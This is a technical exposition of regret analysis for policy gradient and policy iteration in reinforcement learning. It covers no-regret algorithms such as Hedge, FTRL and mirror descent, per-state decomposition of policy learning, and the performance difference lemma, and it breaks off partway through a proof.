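# Regret analysis of policy gradient and policy iteration in reinforcement learning

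## What do regret and reinforcement learning each measure?

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning for agents whose actions earn rewards and also change the situation they face next. The agent's rule for choosing actions is its policy, and the aim is to find a policy that earns the agent as much reward as possible over time. Policy gradient methods adjust a policy's parameters in the direction that raises expected reward. Policy iteration, which is older, alternates between evaluating a policy and improving it.

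Online learning is a separate theory that grew out of game theory and statistics. It studies a learner who repeatedly faces the same choice, with no assumption about where the outcomes come from. It measures the learner's regret, which is how much more the best fixed choice would have earned than the learner did. Regret analysis applies this theory to reinforcement learning by treating an algorithm's successive policies as moves in a repeated game. A bound on regret then gives a bound on how far those policies fall short of the best one.

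### The online learning protocol

The basic game is what Hazan (2019), in *Introduction to Online Convex Optimization*, calls prediction from expert advice. A learner has $A$ actions and plays $T$ rounds. In round $t$:

1. The learner picks a probability distribution $p_t$ over the actions.
2. The environment reveals a reward $r_t(a)$ between 0 and 1 for every action $a$.
3. The learner earns the expected reward $\sum_a p_t(a)\,r_t(a)$.

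The learner commits before seeing the rewards, which may be arbitrary or even chosen by an opponent who knows the algorithm and wants to do harm. Afterwards, the learner sees the rewards of all the actions, including those to which it gave little probability. *Fighting Bandits with a New Kind of Smoothness* (2015) treats the harder version with bandit feedback, in which the learner draws one action from $p_t$ and observes only that action's reward.

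Regret compares the learner's total with that of the best single action in hindsight:

$$\mathrm{Regret}_T=\max_a\sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t(a)\;-\;\sum_{t=1}^{T}\sum_a p_t(a)\,r_t(a).$$

The fixed action on the left is the comparator. A game with two actions and three rounds is enough to show the arithmetic.

| Round | Learner's probabilities (left, right) | Reward of left | Reward of right | Learner earns |
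|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5, 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.7, 0.3 | 0 | 1 | 0.3 |
| 3 | 0.5, 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Total | | 2 | 1 | 1.3 |

Always playing left would have earned 2, so the regret is 2 − 1.3 = 0.7, or about 0.23 per round. A player who switched to the paying action every time would have earned 3, but regret is not measured against that total. Regret can also be negative, since a learner lucky enough to make exactly those switches would have a regret of 2 − 3 = −1.

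### Why a fixed comparator is worth beating

Orabona (2019), in *Online Learning*, builds the definition of regret from an easier game. An opponent draws numbers between 0 and 1 from a fixed distribution, and a player guesses each one, with the squared error as the loss. Someone who knew the distribution would guess its mean every time, so a sensible measure is how much the player's total loss exceeds the loss from guessing the mean. Orabona then drops the assumption about the distribution but keeps the measure, now comparing the player with the best single guess. Orabona admits that this is no longer obviously the right comparison when the numbers are arbitrary, but it is simple and remains useful in many settings.

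One reason to compare the learner with the best fixed action is that the obvious alternatives fail. Suppose a fair coin decides in each round which of two actions gives a reward of 1 and which gives 0. Over $T$ rounds, every learner earns $T/2$ on average, so no algorithm can guarantee a higher total, and total reward doesn't distinguish good algorithms from bad ones. The best *sequence* of actions earns $T$, so every learner trails it by $T/2$ on average. *How to Beat the Adaptive Multi-Armed Bandit* calls competing with unrestricted sequences "clearly a hopeless task". The best fixed action earns only slightly more than $T/2$ on the coin flips, so a learner can hope to keep up with it. When one action is better in most rounds, the best fixed action earns a lot, and the learner has to find that action to keep up.

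A no-regret algorithm is one whose regret grows more slowly than $T$ on every sequence of rewards, so that its average regret tends to zero or below. Despite the name, total regret can still grow. Regret of $\sqrt{T}$ is 100 after ten thousand rounds and 1,000 after a million, but the average falls from 0.01 to 0.001. The learner's average reward therefore catches up with that of the best fixed action.

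This is possible because the rewards stay within a fixed range and the learner can randomise. Hazan points out that without a fixed range, an opponent could keep shrinking the scale of the rewards, so that the learner never makes up for its loss in the first round. If a learner with two actions is deterministic, the opponent can give 0 to the action it is about to pick and 1 to the other. The learner then earns nothing in $T$ rounds, while one of the two fixed actions earns at least $T/2$. Hedge and follow-the-regularised-leader (FTRL), the standard no-regret algorithms, both spread probability over the actions and shift it gradually.

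Orabona traces the idea of regret to the statistician Leonard Savage in 1951 and the name, apparently, to John Milnor in the same year. Savage disliked the name as "charged with emotion". In 1957, James Hannan applied the idea to repeated games, with an algorithm whose average regret goes to zero.

### Markov decision processes

Reinforcement learning is usually modeled as a Markov decision process (MDP), in which, unlike in the online game, the agent's choices affect its later options. The definitions here follow *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods* (Agarwal, Kakade and colleagues, 2019). An MDP has $S$ states and $A$ actions. Taking action $a$ in state $s$ earns a reward $r(s,a)$ between 0 and 1 and leads to state $s'$ with probability $P(s'\mid s,a)$, regardless of earlier history. The agent starts in a state drawn from a distribution $\rho$.

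A policy $\pi$ gives the probability $\pi(a\mid s)$ of each action in each state. Its discounted value is the expected total reward from a state onward, with later rewards shrunk by a discount factor $\gamma$ below 1:

$$V^\pi(s)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{h=0}^{\infty}\gamma^h\,r(s_h,a_h)\;\Big|\;s_0=s\Big].$$

Here $h$ indexes steps within one run of the policy, and $t$ indexes the successive policies of a learning algorithm. Since no reward exceeds 1, no value exceeds $1/(1-\gamma)$, which is 100 when $\gamma=0.99$. The finite-horizon version drops the discount and stops each run, or episode, after $H$ steps, so values lie between 0 and $H$. Value then depends on both the state and the number of steps remaining. $V^\pi(\rho)$ is the average value over starting states.

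The Q-value $Q^\pi(s,a)$ is the expected total reward when the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$ and follows $\pi$ from then on. Subtracting the value $V^\pi(s)$ gives the advantage, $A^\pi(s,a)=Q^\pi(s,a)-V^\pi(s)$, which is positive for actions that do better than the policy's average in that state. (The superscript distinguishes the advantage from $A$, the number of actions.) The advantages in any state average to zero when weighted by the policy's action probabilities.

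The occupancy measure records where a policy spends its time. For discounted problems it is

$$d^\pi_\rho(s)=(1-\gamma)\sum_{h=0}^{\infty}\gamma^h\,\Pr(s_h=s),$$

where the factor $1-\gamma$ makes the numbers sum to one over the states. Multiplying by $\pi(a\mid s)$ gives the occupancy of a state-action pair, and the policy's value is $1/(1-\gamma)$ times the average reward under that occupancy. Finite-horizon papers tend to leave out the scaling. In *Improved Regret via Variance-Aware Policy Optimization in Adversarial MDPs* (2026), for example, the states come in layers, one per step, and a state's occupancy $q^\pi(s)$ is just the probability of passing through it.

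Agarwal and colleagues illustrate these quantities with a small MDP. In the first state, the agent goes on with probability $x$ or quits with no reward. If it goes on, it reaches a second state, where it receives a reward of 1 with probability $y$ and nothing otherwise. If we treat this as a two-step problem without discounting, the policy's value from the first state is $xy$. Going on has Q-value $y$ and quitting has Q-value 0, so at $x=y=\tfrac12$ the value is ¼, the advantage of going on is +¼, and the advantage of quitting is −¼. The occupancy of the second state is $x$.

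The fixed comparator is much more attractive in an MDP than in the bare online game because, as long as the rewards do not change, no policy does better than the best fixed one. This follows from a classical theorem of Bellman and Dreyfus, recalled by Agarwal and colleagues, which guarantees a single policy $\pi^\star$ that is optimal from every starting state. The policy can also be deterministic, with one fixed action per state.

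### Policy gradient and policy iteration

Policy gradient methods write the policy as a function of parameters $\theta$ and climb. A common choice is the softmax, which has one parameter per state-action pair and makes $\pi_\theta(a\mid s)$ proportional to $\exp(\theta_{s,a})$. The gradient of the value has a convenient form:

$$\nabla_\theta V^{\pi_\theta}(\rho)=\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\;\mathbb{E}_{s\sim d^{\pi_\theta}_\rho,\;a\sim\pi_\theta}\big[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a\mid s)\;Q^{\pi_\theta}(s,a)\big].$$

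The update adds a small multiple of this gradient to $\theta$, which makes actions with high Q-values more likely, especially in states that the policy visits often. The gradient is an average over the policy's own behaviour, so an agent can estimate it from experience. *Introduction to MDPs and RL* (Šiška, 2026) describes a version in which the agent runs the current policy, stores the states, actions and outcomes, estimates the gradient from them, updates $\theta$, and discards the data before the next run.

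Policy iteration starts from any policy $\pi$ and computes its value in every state by solving the equations $V^\pi(s)=\sum_a\pi(a\mid s)\big[r(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)V^\pi(s')\big]$, one per state. It then builds a new policy that, in each state, takes an action with the highest Q-value under the old policy. The two steps repeat until the values change by no more than a chosen tolerance. In the classical form, the policy can switch from one action to another in a single step. Softer versions, which only shift probability towards actions that appear better, are much closer to what an online learner does.

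### The missing concavity

For a fixed objective, a short argument normally shows that online learning finds a good solution. Suppose the objective is concave, meaning that its value at the midpoint of any two points is at least the average of its values at those points. If a no-regret algorithm has played $T$ points against this objective, their average value is close to the maximum. By Jensen's inequality, the value at the *average point* is at least as high. *Online convex optimization and no-regret learning* (2018) gives this argument for convex losses.

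The value of a policy is not concave in its probabilities, and the two-step MDP is a counterexample. A policy with $x=y=\tfrac34$ has value 9/16, and one with $x=y=\tfrac14$ has value 1/16, so their average value is 5/16. The policy halfway between them, with $x=y=\tfrac12$, has a value of only 4/16. Agarwal and colleagues choose softmax parameters whose midpoint gives this same halfway policy, so the value is not concave in the parameters either.

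Gradients can also be misleading. The partial derivatives of $xy$ are $y$ with respect to $x$ and $x$ with respect to $y$, so both are zero at $x=y=0$. The agent that always quits is at this point and has a value of 0, while the optimum is 1. This could not happen with a concave function, where a flat point is always a maximum. Kakade and Brantley's lecture slides on natural policy gradient (*NGP*) list non-convexity and flat gradients as the two concerns about plain gradient ascent.

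The difficulty comes from multiplying probabilities along a path. Šiška notes that with a single state, the expected outcome is linear in the action probabilities (although not in the softmax parameters). The same holds at one state of a larger MDP if the Q-values there are held fixed, because the average $\sum_a\pi(a\mid s)Q^\pi(s,a)$ is then linear in that state's probabilities. The performance difference lemma, an identity for the gap in value between two policies, lets a proof work with these linear expressions.

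### Two quantities called regret

Papers in this area use the word "regret" for two different quantities, sometimes within the same proof. Per-state regret belongs to an imaginary online learner stationed at one state $s$. Its distribution in round $t$ is $\pi_t(\cdot\mid s)$, and its rewards are the Q-values of the current policy:

$$\mathrm{Regret}_T(s)=\max_a\sum_{t=1}^{T}Q^{\pi_t}(s,a)-\sum_{t=1}^{T}\sum_a\pi_t(a\mid s)\,Q^{\pi_t}(s,a).$$

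*Scalable Policy-Based RL Algorithms for POMDPs* (2025), which concerns agents that see their state only partly, gives a proof of this kind. In the proof, an "adversary" picks the Q-values each round, and the comparator is one optimal action. No actual opponent is needed, because the Q-values at $s$ change as the policy also changes at all the other states. A guarantee that holds for arbitrary rewards covers these changes without modeling them.

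Cumulative regret is about whole policies. It adds up the shortfall of each policy played:

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big(V^{\pi^\star}(\rho)-V^{\pi_t}(\rho)\big).$$

For an agent that learns by acting, with one policy per episode over $K$ episodes, regret is the reward it gave up while learning. If regret grows in proportion to the number of episodes, the agent is not getting any better. An algorithm that computes everything from a known model loses no actual reward, but the sum is still useful because the best of the $T$ policies has a shortfall no larger than the average. This does not guarantee that the *last* policy is good.

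Per-state regret is usually one ingredient of a bound on cumulative regret. In *Online Markov Decision Processes*, Even-Dar, Kakade and Mansour (2009) studied an agent whose rewards may change after every step, and compared it with the best stationary policy, one that never changes over time. According to *Online Convex Optimization in Adversarial MDPs* (2019), their algorithm runs an experts algorithm in each state, each with its own per-state regret, and the agent's cumulative regret over $T$ steps is of order $\tau^2\sqrt{T\log A}$, where $\tau$ bounds how long the starting point continues to affect the process.

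*Near-Optimal Regret for Policy Optimization in Contextual MDPs* (2026) bounds the regret at each state by $H\sqrt{2K\log A}$. Summing this bound over the $H$ steps of an episode gives $H^2\sqrt{2K\log A}$. This is only one term in the cumulative regret, because the learners receive estimated Q-values, and further terms have to cover the difference between the estimates and the true values.

### Counting iterations and counting data

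One measure of speed is iteration complexity, the number of policy updates an algorithm needs to find a policy whose value is within $\varepsilon$ of optimal. Agarwal and colleagues prove that natural policy gradient, a rescaled form of policy gradient, needs at most $2/((1-\gamma)^2\varepsilon)$ updates when gradients are exact. With $\gamma=0.9$ and $\varepsilon=0.1$, that is 2,000 updates. The bound does not depend on the number of states.

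Sample complexity is the amount of experience an agent needs, measured in steps or episodes, and it can depend heavily on the number of states. An exact update requires the correct Q-value or advantage for every action in every state. An agent without a model has to estimate these values, and the error of an average over $N$ runs shrinks only like $1/\sqrt{N}$, so halving it takes four times the data. A naive agent with ten million states and four actions that tried each state-action pair just once per update would need 80 billion runs for those 2,000 updates, and its estimates would still be poor. Better methods share information between states and reuse old data, but judging how much data they need still requires knowing how much each iteration uses as well as the number of iterations.

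## How do no-regret algorithms keep regret small?

The standard no-regret algorithms keep regret small by changing their choices gradually, and their proofs measure how much reward is lost by adapting slowly. Gradual change avoids the failure of follow-the-leader, a rule that always plays the action that has earned the most so far. On some very simple reward sequences, that rule does much worse than the best fixed action.

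### Follow-the-leader

Orabona's counterexample can be restated with two actions, left and right. In the first round, left gives a reward of ½ and right gives 0. After that, right gives 1 in even rounds and left gives 1 in odd rounds, while the other action gives 0.

| Round | Left's total so far | Right's total so far | Leader | Action that pays | Learner earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0 | left | right | 0 |
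| 3 | 0.5 | 1 | right | left | 0 |
| 4 | 1.5 | 1 | left | right | 0 |
| 5 | 1.5 | 2 | right | left | 0 |

The leader is wrong every time, even though the rewards don't depend on the learner's choices. After 10,000 rounds the learner has earned at most ½, while always playing "right" would have earned 5,000. A learner who ignored the rewards and split the probability evenly would have a regret of only ¼.

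Follow-the-leader works on some problems. In the number-guessing game with squared errors, the leader is the mean of the past numbers, and one new number moves the mean of $t$ numbers by at most $1/t$. *No-Regret Dynamics in the Fenchel Game* (2021) shows more generally that regret grows only logarithmically when the losses are strongly convex, meaning that they curve by at least a fixed amount everywhere. Rewards that are linear in the action probabilities, such as those at a single state of an MDP, have no curvature. Their maximum lies at a corner of the set of distributions, where one action has probability 1, so a tiny change in the totals can move the leader from one corner to another.

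### Adding a regulariser

Follow-the-regularised-leader (FTRL) subtracts a penalty $\psi$, the regulariser, before it picks the leader:

$$p_{t+1}=\arg\max_{p}\Big\{\sum_{i=1}^{t}\langle r_i,p\rangle-\frac{1}{\eta}\psi(p)\Big\},\qquad \langle r,p\rangle=\sum_a r(a)p(a).$$

A smaller learning rate $\eta$ makes the penalty stronger. A common regulariser is the negative entropy $\psi(p)=\sum_a p(a)\ln p(a)$, which is lowest at the uniform distribution. It makes $p_{t+1}(a)$ proportional to $\exp(\eta\sum_{i\le t}r_i(a))$, so a small lead in total reward gives only a small lead in probability.

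On the alternating sequence, the two actions' totals never differ by more than ½. With $\eta=0.0235$, a suitable value for two actions and 10,000 rounds, the learner picks the leader with probability about 0.503. It therefore earns about 0.497 per round, and its regret is about 30, compared with 5,000 for follow-the-leader.

Orabona's analysis of FTRL splits the regret into two parts. For linear rewards and a regulariser that stays the same, it implies that for every comparator $u$

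$$\sum_{t=1}^T\langle r_t,u-p_t\rangle\;\le\;\frac{\psi(u)-\min_p\psi(p)}{\eta}+\sum_{t=1}^T\langle r_t,p_{t+1}-p_t\rangle.$$

The first term comes from the penalty, and the second comes from instability, which is small when consecutive choices are close. Follow-the-leader has no penalty term but incurs the full instability term in every round of the example. Lowering $\eta$ raises the first term and lowers the second, and setting $\eta$ proportional to $1/\sqrt T$ makes both of order $\sqrt T$.

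A deterministic penalty is one way to get stability. According to *Lecture Notes* (2019), a course on optimisation for machine learning, Kalai and Vempala instead used random noise as the regulariser in the paper where they coined the name "follow-the-leader".

### Online gradient descent

Online gradient descent keeps only its current choice and moves it a little way in the direction of the latest gradient. The choice $x_t$ can be any point in a closed convex set $\mathcal K$, and the rewards $f_t$ can be any concave functions on it. With $g_t=\nabla f_t(x_t)$, the update is

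$$x_{t+1}=\Pi_{\mathcal K}(x_t+\eta g_t),$$

where $\Pi_{\mathcal K}$ projects a point outside the set onto the nearest point inside. Let $D$ be the diameter of the set and $G$ a bound on the length of the gradients. The regret is then at most $DG\sqrt T$, and the whole proof consists of tracking the squared distance to a comparator $u$.

1. Projection never increases the distance to a point of $\mathcal K$. If $y$ lies outside the set, the triangle with corners $y$, $\Pi_{\mathcal K}(y)$ and $u$ has an angle of at least 90 degrees at $\Pi_{\mathcal K}(y)$, so the side from $y$ to $u$ is the longest. Hence
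$$\|x_{t+1}-u\|^2\le\|x_t+\eta g_t-u\|^2=\|x_t-u\|^2-2\eta\langle g_t,u-x_t\rangle+\eta^2\|g_t\|^2.$$

2. A concave function lies below its tangents, so $f_t(u)-f_t(x_t)\le\langle g_t,u-x_t\rangle$. Rearranging step 1 then gives
$$f_t(u)-f_t(x_t)\le\frac{\|x_t-u\|^2-\|x_{t+1}-u\|^2}{2\eta}+\frac{\eta}{2}\|g_t\|^2.$$

3. When the rounds are added up, each distance appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so all but the first and last cancel. The last has a minus sign and can be dropped. This leaves
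$$\sum_{t=1}^T\big(f_t(u)-f_t(x_t)\big)\le\frac{\|x_1-u\|^2}{2\eta}+\frac{\eta}{2}\sum_{t=1}^T\|g_t\|^2\le\frac{D^2}{2\eta}+\frac{\eta G^2T}{2}.$$

4. The choice $\eta=D/(G\sqrt T)$ makes the two terms equal, and their sum is $DG\sqrt T$.

Whenever the learner does worse than $u$ by more than a small allowance, it also moves closer to $u$, which it can do only a limited number of times. The allowance, $\eta\|g_t\|^2/2$, exists because the learner chooses before it sees the reward. The proof needs only the tangent inequality in step 2. Orabona warns against explaining the result by saying that gradients point towards the optimum, an intuition that is wrong even for a single unchanging function.

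Setting the step size in step 4 requires knowing $T$ in advance. Hazan instead uses step sizes that shrink as $D/(G\sqrt t)$, which raises the bound only to $\tfrac32DG\sqrt T$.

### Mirror descent and the proof for Hedge

The gradient step is also the solution of a small optimisation problem, in which the learner maximises the latest linear reward minus a penalty for moving:

$$x_{t+1}=\arg\max_{x\in\mathcal K}\Big\{\eta\langle g_t,x\rangle-\tfrac12\|x-x_t\|^2\Big\}.$$

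Mirror descent replaces the squared distance with another measure of movement, the Bregman divergence $B_\psi(x;y)=\psi(x)-\psi(y)-\langle\nabla\psi(y),x-y\rangle$. This is the gap at $x$ between a convex function $\psi$ and its tangent at $y$. Half the squared length as $\psi$ gives back online gradient descent. For probability distributions, the negative entropy gives the KL divergence,

$$\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)=\sum_a q(a)\ln\frac{q(a)}{p(a)},$$

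which is zero when $q=p$ and positive otherwise. Mirror descent with this penalty is Hedge:

$$p_{t+1}(a)=\frac{p_t(a)\,e^{\eta r_t(a)}}{Z_t},\qquad Z_t=\sum_b p_t(b)\,e^{\eta r_t(b)}.$$

Both the update and its regret bound come from one identity. Substituting the formula for $p_{t+1}$ into $\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p_{t+1})$ shows that for every distribution $q$

$$\eta\langle r_t,q\rangle-\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p_t)=\ln Z_t-\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p_{t+1}).$$

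The left side is the quantity that mirror descent maximises. The right side is largest when $q=p_{t+1}$, which confirms the update. For the regret bound, let $q$ be the comparator, for example the distribution that always plays the best action in hindsight, and rearrange:

$$\eta\langle r_t,q\rangle=\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p_t)-\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p_{t+1})+\ln Z_t.$$

The remaining task is to bound $\ln Z_t$. Suppose that the rewards in each round lie in a range of width $B$. As a function of $\eta$, $\ln Z_t$ starts at 0 with slope $\langle r_t,p_t\rangle$, and its second derivative is the variance of the reward under some distribution over the actions. The variance of a quantity confined to a range of width $B$ is at most $B^2/4$. Therefore

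$$\ln Z_t\le\eta\langle r_t,p_t\rangle+\frac{\eta^2B^2}{8},$$

a fact known as Hoeffding's lemma. Substituting it, dividing by $\eta$ and summing over the rounds gives

$$\sum_{t=1}^T\langle r_t,q-p_t\rangle\le\frac{\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p_1)-\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p_{T+1})}{\eta}+\frac{\eta B^2T}{8}\le\frac{\ln A}{\eta}+\frac{\eta B^2T}{8}.$$

The last step uses a uniform start, from which no distribution over $A$ actions has a KL divergence above $\ln A$. With $\eta=\sqrt{8\ln A/(B^2T)}$ the bound becomes

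$$\mathrm{Regret}_T\le B\sqrt{\frac{T\ln A}{2}}.$$

The argument has the same structure as the one for gradient descent, with KL divergence in place of squared distance. It assumes very little about the rewards. They can depend on the learner's past choices, as Q-values do, and their range can be wider than 1, which is why $B$ stays in the formula. Only the width of the range matters, because adding the same constant to every action's reward multiplies all the weights equally and leaves the probabilities unchanged. The identity also holds for the reward estimates that a learner with bandit feedback has to use, although their range can be much wider.

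### FTRL and mirror descent can coincide

FTRL adds up the whole history, while mirror descent starts from its last choice and looks only at the newest reward. With entropy they nevertheless produce the same probabilities. Applying the Hedge update repeatedly from $p_1(a)=1/A$ gives

$$p_{t+1}(a)=\frac{\exp\big(\eta\sum_{i=1}^t r_i(a)\big)}{\sum_b\exp\big(\eta\sum_{i=1}^t r_i(b)\big)},$$

since the normalising factors are the same for all actions and cancel. This is exactly the FTRL formula with negative entropy. The match needs a uniform start because $\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,p_1)$ is then $\ln A+\sum_a p(a)\ln p(a)$, and so differs from the regulariser only by a constant.

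Mirror descent and FTRL can differ when choices reach the edge of the set. Gradient descent projects back and continues from the projected point, whereas FTRL keeps the full totals. They can also differ when the learning rate changes over time. Orabona shows that FTRL with an entropy penalty growing like $\sqrt t$ does not need to know $T$ in advance. For rewards in a range of width $B$, its bound is $B\sqrt{T\ln A}$, a factor of $\sqrt2$ above tuned Hedge. The corresponding bound for mirror descent is useless, because the KL divergence from a later choice to the comparator can be arbitrarily large. McMahan (2014), in *A Survey of Algorithms and Analysis for Adaptive Online Learning*, still proves that every adaptive mirror descent algorithm is equivalent to an FTRL update with a matching regulariser.

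### Ten actions and ten thousand rounds

Suppose there are 10 actions, with rewards between 0 and 1, and 10,000 rounds. With a learning rate of 0.043, Hedge's regret is at most $\sqrt{10{,}000\times\ln 10/2}$, or about 107, which is roughly 0.01 per round. If one action earns 1 in the first round and the others earn 0, its probability rises from 0.1 to about 0.104. If the rewards are the same in every round, its probability reaches about 0.89 after 100 rounds.

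The set of distributions has diameter $\sqrt2$, and a vector of ten rewards has length at most $\sqrt{10}$, so the bound $DG\sqrt T$ for online gradient descent is $\sqrt{20}\times100$, or about 447.

Part of this gap comes from using loose values for $D$ and $G$. Adding the same constant to every reward doesn't change the update after projection onto the set of distributions, so the rewards can be centred around zero, which halves $G$. Starting from the uniform distribution shortens the distance to the comparator. Together, these changes lower the bound to 150, but they don't remove the difference in how the bounds grow with the number of actions.

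| Bound on regret after 10,000 rounds | 10 actions | 1,000 actions |
|---|---|---|
| Hedge | 107 | 186 |
| Gradient descent, refined | 150 | 1,580 |
| Gradient descent, $DG\sqrt T$ | 447 | 4,472 |

In the worst case, Hedge's regret bound grows as $\sqrt{\ln A}$ with the number of actions $A$, while gradient descent's grows as $\sqrt A$. Orabona notes that gradient descent can have the smaller bound when rewards have a special structure. For example, if at most one action has a nonzero reward in each round, the reward vector has length at most 1. With 10 actions, gradient descent from a uniform start then has a bound of 95, slightly better than Hedge's 107.

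### Why √T cannot be improved in general

The earlier coin-flip game, in which every learner earns $T/2$ on average, shows that no algorithm can do much better on all reward sequences. The number of heads typically differs from $T/2$ by an amount of order $\sqrt T$, so the better action in hindsight earns more than $T/2$ by that amount. The expected difference is close to $\sqrt{T/(2\pi)}$, or about 40 after 10,000 rounds. This is also the learner's average regret over all coin sequences, so at least one sequence must give the learner at least that much regret.

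Orabona extends the argument to every bounded convex set. A coin flip now determines which of the two points farthest apart gets the higher reward, and every algorithm has regret of at least $DG\sqrt{T/8}$ on some sequence. Online gradient descent is therefore within a factor of $\sqrt8$, about 2.8, of the best possible guarantee. For large $T$ and $A$, the smallest worst-case regret that any algorithm can achieve approaches $\sqrt{T\ln A/2}$, which is Hedge's bound. With two actions, a lower regret is possible. Thomas Cover found an algorithm in 1965 whose regret approaches $\sqrt{T/(2\pi)}$, which is about 40 for $T = 10{,}000$, compared with Hedge's guarantee of 59.

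These lower bounds depend on rewards that nobody can predict. They do not rule out much smaller regret on sequences with a pattern.

### Using a guess of the next reward

Predictive mirror descent takes a guess $m_{t+1}$ of the next reward vector and acts on it in advance. When the true reward arrives, the next update removes the old guess and puts in the truth. In Orabona's one-step version, with $m_1=0$, the update is

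$$p_{t+1}=\arg\max_p\Big\{\eta\langle r_t-m_t+m_{t+1},\,p\rangle-B_\psi(p;p_t)\Big\}.$$

With the KL penalty and a uniform start, the regret is at most

$$\frac{\ln A}{\eta}+\frac{\eta}{2}\sum_{t=1}^T\max_a\big(r_t(a)-m_t(a)\big)^2.$$

The regret bound now depends on the errors in the guesses rather than on the rewards themselves. A natural guess is the previous reward vector. If no reward moves by more than 0.01 between rounds, the squared errors over 10,000 rounds add up to at most 2, including 1 for the first round. With 10 actions and a learning rate tuned to this total, the regret bound is about 3, compared with Hedge's 107. If the guesses are worthless but stay between 0 and 1, a smaller learning rate still gives a bound of $\sqrt{2T\ln A}$, which is twice Hedge's. However, the learner needs some idea of the total error to set the rate well.

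The previous reward is a very poor guess on the alternating sequence, where the reward from two rounds ago would be right almost every time. The theorem holds however the guesses are produced, so a second learning algorithm could supply them.

The same idea works for FTRL, which adds the guess $m_{t+1}$ to its reward totals before choosing. Li, Tsuchiya and Yamanishi (2026), in *Data- and Variance-dependent Regret Bounds for Online Tabular MDPs*, use this version to get regret bounds that shrink when the losses change little from one episode to the next. An agent observes only the losses along its path, so their guess moves a quarter of the way towards the observed loss for each visited state-action pair and does not change for the others. Li and colleagues call the method "optimistic", as is usual in the literature, but this sense of the word is unrelated to the optimism that makes an agent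 explore.

### Comparators that change

An algorithm can have low regret against a fixed action and still perform very poorly. Suppose left gives a reward of 1 in each of the first 5,000 rounds and right gives 1 in each of the next 5,000. By the end of the first half, Hedge puts almost all its probability on left, and right needs the entire second half to catch up. Hedge collects a total reward of about 29 in the second half. Its regret over the whole game is still only about ½, because each fixed action would also have collected just 5,000. *An Efficient Interior-Point Method for Online Convex Optimization* (2023) describes this as a known weakness of FTRL, whose regret on a stretch of rounds can be proportional to the length of the stretch.

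Dynamic regret compares the learner with a sequence of choices $u_1,\dots,u_T$:

$$\sum_{t=1}^T\langle r_t,u_t\rangle-\sum_{t=1}^T\langle r_t,p_t\rangle.$$

A comparator that can change freely could predict every coin flip correctly, so a useful bound has to depend on how much the comparator moves. The usual measure is the path length $P=\sum_{t=1}^{T-1}\|u_{t+1}-u_t\|$. Online gradient descent with its ordinary step size has dynamic regret of at most $(D+P)G\sqrt T$.

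Against the comparator that switches once, from left to right, this bound is 400. Gradient descent's actual dynamic regret is about 126, while Hedge's is about 5,000. Gradient descent recovers quickly here because, once left has probability 1, projection cancels the effect of further wins. After the switch, moving all the probability to right takes only 200 rounds.

The bound is useful as long as $P$ grows more slowly than $\sqrt T$. A step size tuned to $P$ improves it to $G\sqrt{T(D^2+2DP)}$, which stays useful as long as $P$ grows more slowly than $T$, but nobody knows $P$ beforehand. The ADER algorithm, which Orabona presents, instead runs several copies of gradient descent, each with twice the step size of the one before, and weights them with Hedge. It achieves the tuned bound up to a constant factor and a small extra term. For 10,000 rounds, it needs ten copies.

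Good predictions of the next reward help keep regret small when that reward resembles one already seen, even if the comparator is fixed. Dynamic regret matters when the best choice changes over time, as it can in an MDP whose rewards drift. If the rewards are fixed, one policy is optimal throughout, so ordinary regret is enough.

### Comparators that depend on the learner's choice

A different kind of comparator applies a fixed rule $\phi$ to each of the learner's choices, so $x_t$ is compared with $\phi(x_t)$. Always playing $u$ is the special case $\phi(x)=u$. Soleymani, Farina and Jaillet (2026), in *Exact-Form Regret for Gradient Descent, Mirror Descent and Follow-the-Regularized-Leader*, work out which rules the standard algorithms can match without modification.

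For online gradient descent, the condition is that the displacement $x-\phi(x)$ be the gradient of some function $\Psi$. If $\Psi$ is also smooth enough, the regret against $\phi$ is of order $\sqrt T$. Away from the edge of the set, a step of $\eta g_t$ changes $\Psi$ by about $\eta\langle g_t,x_t-\phi(x_t)\rangle$, which is minus $\eta$ times the regret in that round. The intermediate values of $\Psi$ again cancel when these changes are summed, so the total regret is roughly the overall drop in $\Psi$ divided by $\eta$, plus a term proportional to $\eta T$. Choosing $\Psi(x)=\tfrac12\|x-u\|^2$ gives the earlier distance argument for a fixed comparator $u$.

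The condition fails for a rule that rotates every point of a disc by 90 degrees about its centre. An opponent can choose rewards that push the learner around a circle, and at every point the rotated choice lies further in the direction of the push. Soleymani and colleagues prove that such circulation leads to linear regret, under conditions on the smoothness of the rule and the step sizes.

Mirror descent and FTRL have corresponding conditions, each with its own geometry. These conditions can differ at the boundary of the set, where Soleymani and colleagues construct a rule against which mirror descent has regret of order $\sqrt T$ and FTRL has linear regret. Their main application is to equilibria in games. A proof that compares a policy with one optimal action at each state requires only the fixed comparator.

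## How can choosing a policy be split into one online learning problem per state?

A policy consists of action probabilities for every state, so it can be learned by running a separate online learner in each state, with the current policy's Q-values as rewards. The learners do not coordinate, and each one's rewards depend on what all the others do. This approach still works because of the performance difference lemma, an identity that splits the value gap between two policies into one term per state.

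### The performance difference lemma

For any two policies $\pi'$ and $\pi$ and any starting distribution $\rho$,

$$V^{\pi'}(\rho)-V^{\pi}(\rho)=\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\sum_s d^{\pi'}_\rho(s)\sum_a \pi'(a\mid s)\,A^{\pi}(s,a).$$

The weights come from the states that $\pi'$ visits, while the advantages are those of $\pi$. Since the advantages of $\pi$ average to zero under its own action probabilities, the inner sum also equals $\sum_a\big(\pi'(a\mid s)-\pi(a\mid s)\big)Q^\pi(s,a)$.

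Agarwal and colleagues credit the lemma to Kakade and Langford's *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning* (2002) and prove it with a telescoping sum along a trajectory.

1. Run $\pi'$ from a state $s_0$, and let $s_0,a_0,s_1,a_1,\dots$ be the states and actions along the way. In the following sum, every value except the first appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign:
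$$\sum_{h=0}^\infty\gamma^h\big(\gamma V^\pi(s_{h+1})-V^\pi(s_h)\big)=-V^\pi(s_0).$$

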